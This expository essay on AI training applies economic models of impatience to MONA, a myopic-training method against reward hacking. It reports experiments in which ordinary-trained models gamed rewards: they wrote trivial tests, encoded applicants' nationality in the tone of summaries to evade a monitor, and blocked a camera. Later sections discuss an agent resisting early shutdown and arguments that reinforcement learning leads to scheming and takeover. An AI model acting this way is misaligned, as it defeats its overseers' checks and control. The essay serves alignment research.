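An agent that copies an impatient person will still cut the work short, even if it is only imitating. Imitation also makes the agent's type harder to assign. If the same model is patient as a finance minister and impatient as a child, its β and β-hat describe the model together with its instructions. A model could also copy people's forecasts from one kind of text and their behaviour from another. People often write that they will start tomorrow, so such a model might look naive without having preferences that change over time. The test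 of plan, forecast and act would detect the mismatch but would not show what caused it.

### Whether a model would pay to be bound

None of these studies let a model give something up to restrict its own later choices, so none could have found a model that would. A small change to the marshmallow task would allow this. Before the marshmallow appears, the agent could give up part of the final reward to remove the option of eating early. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, an agent prefers in advance to wait, since two marshmallows are worth 0.8 and one is worth 0.4. Once it can eat, it compares 1 with 0.8 and eats. A sophisticated agent would give up anything less than one of the two marshmallows to remove that option. A naive agent with the same β would give up nothing, and neither would an agent that really is going to wait.

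Researchers would also have to offer the opposite restriction, which removes the option of waiting, as Carrera and colleagues did with their gym members. A model that picks whichever option is listed first would accept both restrictions, so its choices would not be evidence about self-control. Even a model that paid only for the useful restriction might be copying people's advice about willpower, or might have learned from repeated rewards to choose it without predicting anything, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish's agent did. So the researchers would still need to ask the model what it expected to do without the restriction.

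## Rewarding a short-sighted policy for long-horizon work

An employer has to take a worker's impatience as given, but someone who trains a policy can choose how far ahead it looks. They may choose a short horizon to limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in ways its designer never intended. A policy trained on the total reward of a long task learns whatever earns that total, including such hacks. Reward hacking is hardest to detect when it takes several steps, because each step may look harmless and an early one can undermine later checks.

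*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, proposes a way to get long tasks done without a long horizon. The policy learns only from the reward for its current step, and an overseer adds to that reward a forecast of how useful the step will be later.

### One step of reward and a forecast

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent at step i picks the action that maximises

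r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …

MONA drops every term after the first, which is the same as setting γ to 0, and adds an approval term:

r_i + A_i.

A_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, and it can take as long as it needs, but its estimate must not use the action's actual consequences.

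In the gym problem, membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit of 30 comes one step later. A policy with γ = 0 never joins. Suppose the overseer thinks members should exercise. It gives buying a membership an approval of 14, the value of exercising afterward (30 − 16), so buying is worth 14 − 1 = 13. It gives exercising an approval of 30, so exercising is worth 30 − 16 = 14. The policy then joins and exercises, even though it counts only immediate rewards.

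The approvals for buying and exercising have to be consistent. If the overseer gave 14 for buying but only 10 for exercising, the policy would buy a membership but not exercise, like the naive agent. The policy makes no forecast of its own here, so the overseer's forecast plays the role of β-hat.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the state, reward and approval of its current step, but not those of later steps. It may still try to make the current step look better than it is, but it gains nothing by preparing a trick for later.

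### Three experiments

In the two experiments with language models, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards. They differed only in whether training credited the first step with the reward for the second.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the code. An AI judge scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on coverage. The reward for the code depended on the share of those tests it passed. Because the model already coded well, Farquhar and colleagues left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer.

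After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on good tests it had not written.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70 percent of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

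The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent's score was nearly perfect, and the monitor found almost nothing. But when the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent gave up 30 percent of the decisions, as the designers' rule against using nationality required.

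These two tasks have only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about long tasks. The third, Camera Dropbox, runs for up to 50 steps, but in a toy world, a 4-by-4 grid where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both.

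Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the results from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, and adds small experiments of his own:

| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did what the designers wanted | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns confirm the original figures but don't come from a new training run. They also depend on an ideal overseer, because the approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly. For the last column, Heath replaced that overseer with two simple classifiers trained on examples, one to predict good behaviour and the other to predict hacking. He trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. The agent usually failed at the task.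 He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack, so the 0 percent in that column is weak evidence of safety.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated worse overseers by adding random noise to the ideal approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, which made hacking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, a one-step agent neither hacked nor solved the task.

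In another test, training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes what the agent gains from hacking, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering it.

In a fourth experiment, left out of the main paper, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no collusion for MONA to prevent.

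### When the overseer looks at results

Hacking returned in the loan task when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on evidence instead of a forecast. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the decision, and used its score as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

They rank the possible overseers by how much the approval depends on outcomes. In the safest version, the overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task itself. This is restrictive, because the overseer needs a complete plan of its own. They expect it will often be best for the overseer to judge how useful a step is, assuming the agent will carry on with the task, without seeing what the agent then does. A prediction market would be riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score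 and bid the approval up, and the overseer would never learn why. At the far end, the overseer plays out the whole task and copies the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

One theorem in the MONA paper shows the same problem. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds that policy. The paper presents this as proof that the method can match ordinary training. But if the best policy under the measured reward is to block the camera, that approval teaches the agent to do so. The method protects against hacking only when the overseer's forecast differs from the measured reward where that reward favors hacking.

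### The gym subsidy with β set to zero

The gym that served a sophisticated customer cut the price of each visit by (1 − β)δb, the part of the health benefit that she ignored when deciding whether to go. MONA's approval does the same for an agent with β = 0, which ignores the whole benefit. The price cut and the approval both reward the agent at the time of the effort for a benefit that comes later.

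The subsidy corrects a bias, so that the customer does what her long-run preferences favor. MONA keeps the horizon short on purpose and leaves the overseer to decide what the future is worth. Let b be the later reward that a step will really earn, as measured, and f the overseer's forecast of it. With δ = 1, an agent that receives a subsidy of (1 − β)f takes the step if its cost is at most

βb + (1 − β)f.

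Suppose that blocking the camera costs 3 and raises the later measured reward by 10, and that the overseer sees no use in it, so f = 0. Any agent with β above 0.3 blocks the camera. Only an agent with β close to 0 depends on the overseer's opinion, and an agent with β = 0 considers only that opinion.

The same term explains the method's drawback. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts but proved brilliant. An overseer would have given the move an f near 0, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably not have found it. They therefore recommend MONA when developers don't trust their measure of success. In early 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, because the harm from reward hacking was still limited and better monitoring would usually be enough.

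A designer can compromise by letting the agent count rewards from the next M steps and adding approval for what comes after. The agent then has a rolling horizon, which can make it change its plans. More foresight doesn't always help. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### What critics asked

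MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, an agent sometimes wrote code that simply listed the expected answer to each test. The paper recommends making steps small enough for the overseer to judge each one accurately.

Readers raised several objections to *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper. One asked whether an agent that uses a computer would learn to please its judges instead of doing the work. Shah replied that an overseer might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, but would then approve going back and clicking the right link. He expected the agent to be inefficient but still useful. He also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, a small exception to the ban on using outcomes.

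Another reader asked for tests on tasks that hadn't been chosen for being hackable. The researchers agreed, but said they had moved on to other work. Until someone runs those tests, we won't know how much performance is lost on ordinary long tasks.

### Final rewards, milestones, locked plans and menus

MONA is one way to reward a policy that ignores the future, but other policies need other rewards. The table uses the project whose stages take 1 and 7 units of effort, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 for the resolute, sophisticated and naive policies. It gives the smallest total reward that gets the project finished, both when the reward comes one step after the project ends and when it comes on completing each stage. The last column assumes a final reward of 10 and no way to quit after starting.

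| Policy | One final reward | Reward at each stage | Final reward of 10, no quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, γ = 1 | 8 | 8 | Finishes |
| Resolute | 9 | 8 | Finishes |
| Sophisticated | 14 | 8 | Finishes |
| Naive | 14 | 8 | Finishes |
| Short-sighted, γ = 0 | None is enough | 8 | Never starts |

An employer has to pay the reward, so it would look for the smallest one that works. A training reward is only a number, so the trainer can set it to 14 as easily as 8. For every policy except the short-sighted one, the simplest approach is to make the final reward large compared with the effort the work takes.

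This advice fails when the policy can fake the result. Suppose it can replace the second stage with a forgery that costs 3. The forgery earns the same final reward as honest work, so every policy that would have finished honestly prefers to forge, and raising the reward doesn't change that. MONA helps only if the forgery needs preparation in an earlier step, or if the overseer recognises it and refuses to approve it.

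Milestones work for all five policies if each reward matches the effort its stage takes, 1 for the first and 7 for the second. If the trainer instead splits the same total evenly, every policy in the table does the first stage and then quits, because the second stage takes an effort of 7 and earns only 4. Even the patient policy quits, since it keeps the first reward either way.

Milestones also don't prevent hacking by a policy with a long horizon. The ordinary agents in the coding and loan tasks were rewarded for the first step too, and they learned to earn that reward while preparing the hack. The MONA agent avoided this because it had both a milestone and a horizon that ended there.

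A locked plan helps only the naive and sophisticated policies, since the patient and resolute ones finish anyway and the short-sighted one won't start. Locking is risky because circumstances can change. If the second stage turns out to take 20 units of effort, the locked policy puts in 21 units for a reward of 10. The lock should have an exception for such cases, and it should never prevent people from stopping the task.

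Menus are the least useful of the four. In the project where a naive agent needed an option it would never use, a reward of 16 got the work done in 14 units of effort. A trainer can remove the harder route, raise the reward to 18, and get the work done in 12. An employer might prefer the menu because it saves 2 in reward, but a trainer gains nothing from a smaller reward. The menu also stops working if the policy becomes sophisticated by learning from its own later behaviour.

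### Why not just change the discounting?

A policy does not choose whether to accept a contract and has no outside option, so there is no participation constraint. Training also shapes the policy's preferences, so a trainer who finds that a policy is naive could make it resolute by scoring whole episodes from the first step, instead of designing rewards around its bias.

This objection seems right for a policy trained from scratch and then frozen. It removes the need for menus and most reasons to lock a plan. The incentive constraint still matters, because a policy learns whatever the reward favors, and a longer horizon gives it more unintended ways to earn reward. The objection is also weaker in three situations.

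The first case is when a policy already has preferences before this training starts. Developers usually start from a language model trained on human text, which may have copied people's impatience or their habits of speech. Farquhar and colleagues found an example by accident. In one run of the loan task, they reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and still hid the information in its tone. They think it already tended to avoid the subject, so it rarely produced the behaviour that training was supposed to reward. Changing the discounting may fail in the same way if the policy hardly ever tries the patient action.

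The second is when the policy works outside its training conditions. A resolute policy trained on 50-step episodes has no plan for step 51, and software that restarts it at every step with a fresh goal may bring back the reversals that training had removed. A trained policy may also have learned a goal that differs from its reward, and it could then use a commitment device that its trainers did not ask for. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such an agent, even if trained with MONA, might take a single action that commits its future selves to its own goals.

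Byrnes (2025) goes much further in *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming*. He argues that if an AI's competence comes mostly from reinforcement learning, almost every reward function in the literature will eventually make it pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to take over. If he is right, choosing a different discount factor won't be enough. But the MONA experiments can't test his claim, because it is about much more capable systems than the ones they used.

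The third case is when the person who wants the work done didn't train the model. A company that rents a language model can't change how the model discounts future rewards. It can write instructions, divide the work, set deadlines, check each stage and remove options, much as an employer does. The model may also decline the work, which brings back something like a participation constraint.

A promised reward may not work, since the model never receives the money. Milestones and restrictions are safer tools for a company whose agent abandons long tasks, since they limit or check what the model does whether or not it cares about being paid. The company would still need the test of plan, forecast and act to find out why the agent abandons those tasks.

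### An agent with an end date

A trainer who can choose the horizon could also make it end on a fixed date. Some alignment researchers call this time-bounded utility. The agent has a clock and earns its ordinary reward until time T, after which it receives a large penalty if it is still running. The penalty is

C × T × (highest reward per step − lowest reward per step),

where C is a number the designer picks.

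Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry and can earn a reward between 0 and 1 each minute, for at most 10 in total. With C = 100, the penalty for failing to shut down on time is 1,000, so a 1 percent risk of staying on carries an expected penalty of 10, as much as the robot could earn from the whole task. The best policy therefore shuts down on time with at least 99 percent probability, as long as some policy is certain to shut down on time. Because the horizon is fixed, the agent keeps its plans and has no reason to rewrite its preferences.

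Unlike a MONA agent, this robot plans over many steps until its time is up, so it may still learn multi-step hacks. It may also have reason to protect itself. If it estimates more than a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off early, it gains by using two of its ten minutes to prevent that. It would have no reason to try if prevention required taking a day to gain control of its surroundings.

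Other problems come from outside the robot's schedule. An agent that cares about the distant future could offer to fold the laundry now in exchange for the robot's help with its plans, and the robot would lose nothing by agreeing. If the robot isn't sure that its clock is right or that it has shut down, it may try to get something else to finish switching it off. The guarantee also covers only the best policy for the stated reward, and a trained policy may behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

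### Short-sighted agents that act as if they cared

Even an agent that counts only its own reward may act for the long term. Suppose the agent in each episode can press a button that adds 1 to its own reward but subtracts 10 from the reward of the agent in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it. If all of them press it, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none do, each gets 0.

An agent that takes its predecessor's choice as given presses the button. But the agents are copies of one another, so one may reason that its predecessor decided the same way it is deciding now. By that reasoning, refraining is better by 9, and a series of short-sighted agents behaves like one patient agent. Researchers worry about this because an AI that hides its aims during training also gives up something now for a later gain, and a short horizon was supposed to rule that out.

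Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. Suppose instead that pressing the button takes 10 from every agent after episode 1,000, including the one that presses it if it is past that point. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is past episode 1,000 does better not to press the button. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) mentions related possibilities that it calls speculative, such as an AI that helps later AIs take over because it expects them to reward it afterwards, or a short-sighted one that believes it is in a simulation.

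A reader of the blog post on MONA pointed out that economists have studied a similar conflict between successive generations. Each generation cares only about itself but can foresee that the next will undo its policies, so it may want to limit what the next can do. Farquhar and colleagues replied that they hoped for little conflict between an agent's steps, because the overseer approves steps that serve one long plan, but that a bad enough overseer could cause such conflict.

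Training that credits each press only with the reward of its own episode teaches the agent to press. But if a developer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest average reward over many episodes, they will keep the one that never presses, which averages 0 against −9. Selecting policies this way can therefore lengthen the horizon even if the developer set it to a single episode.
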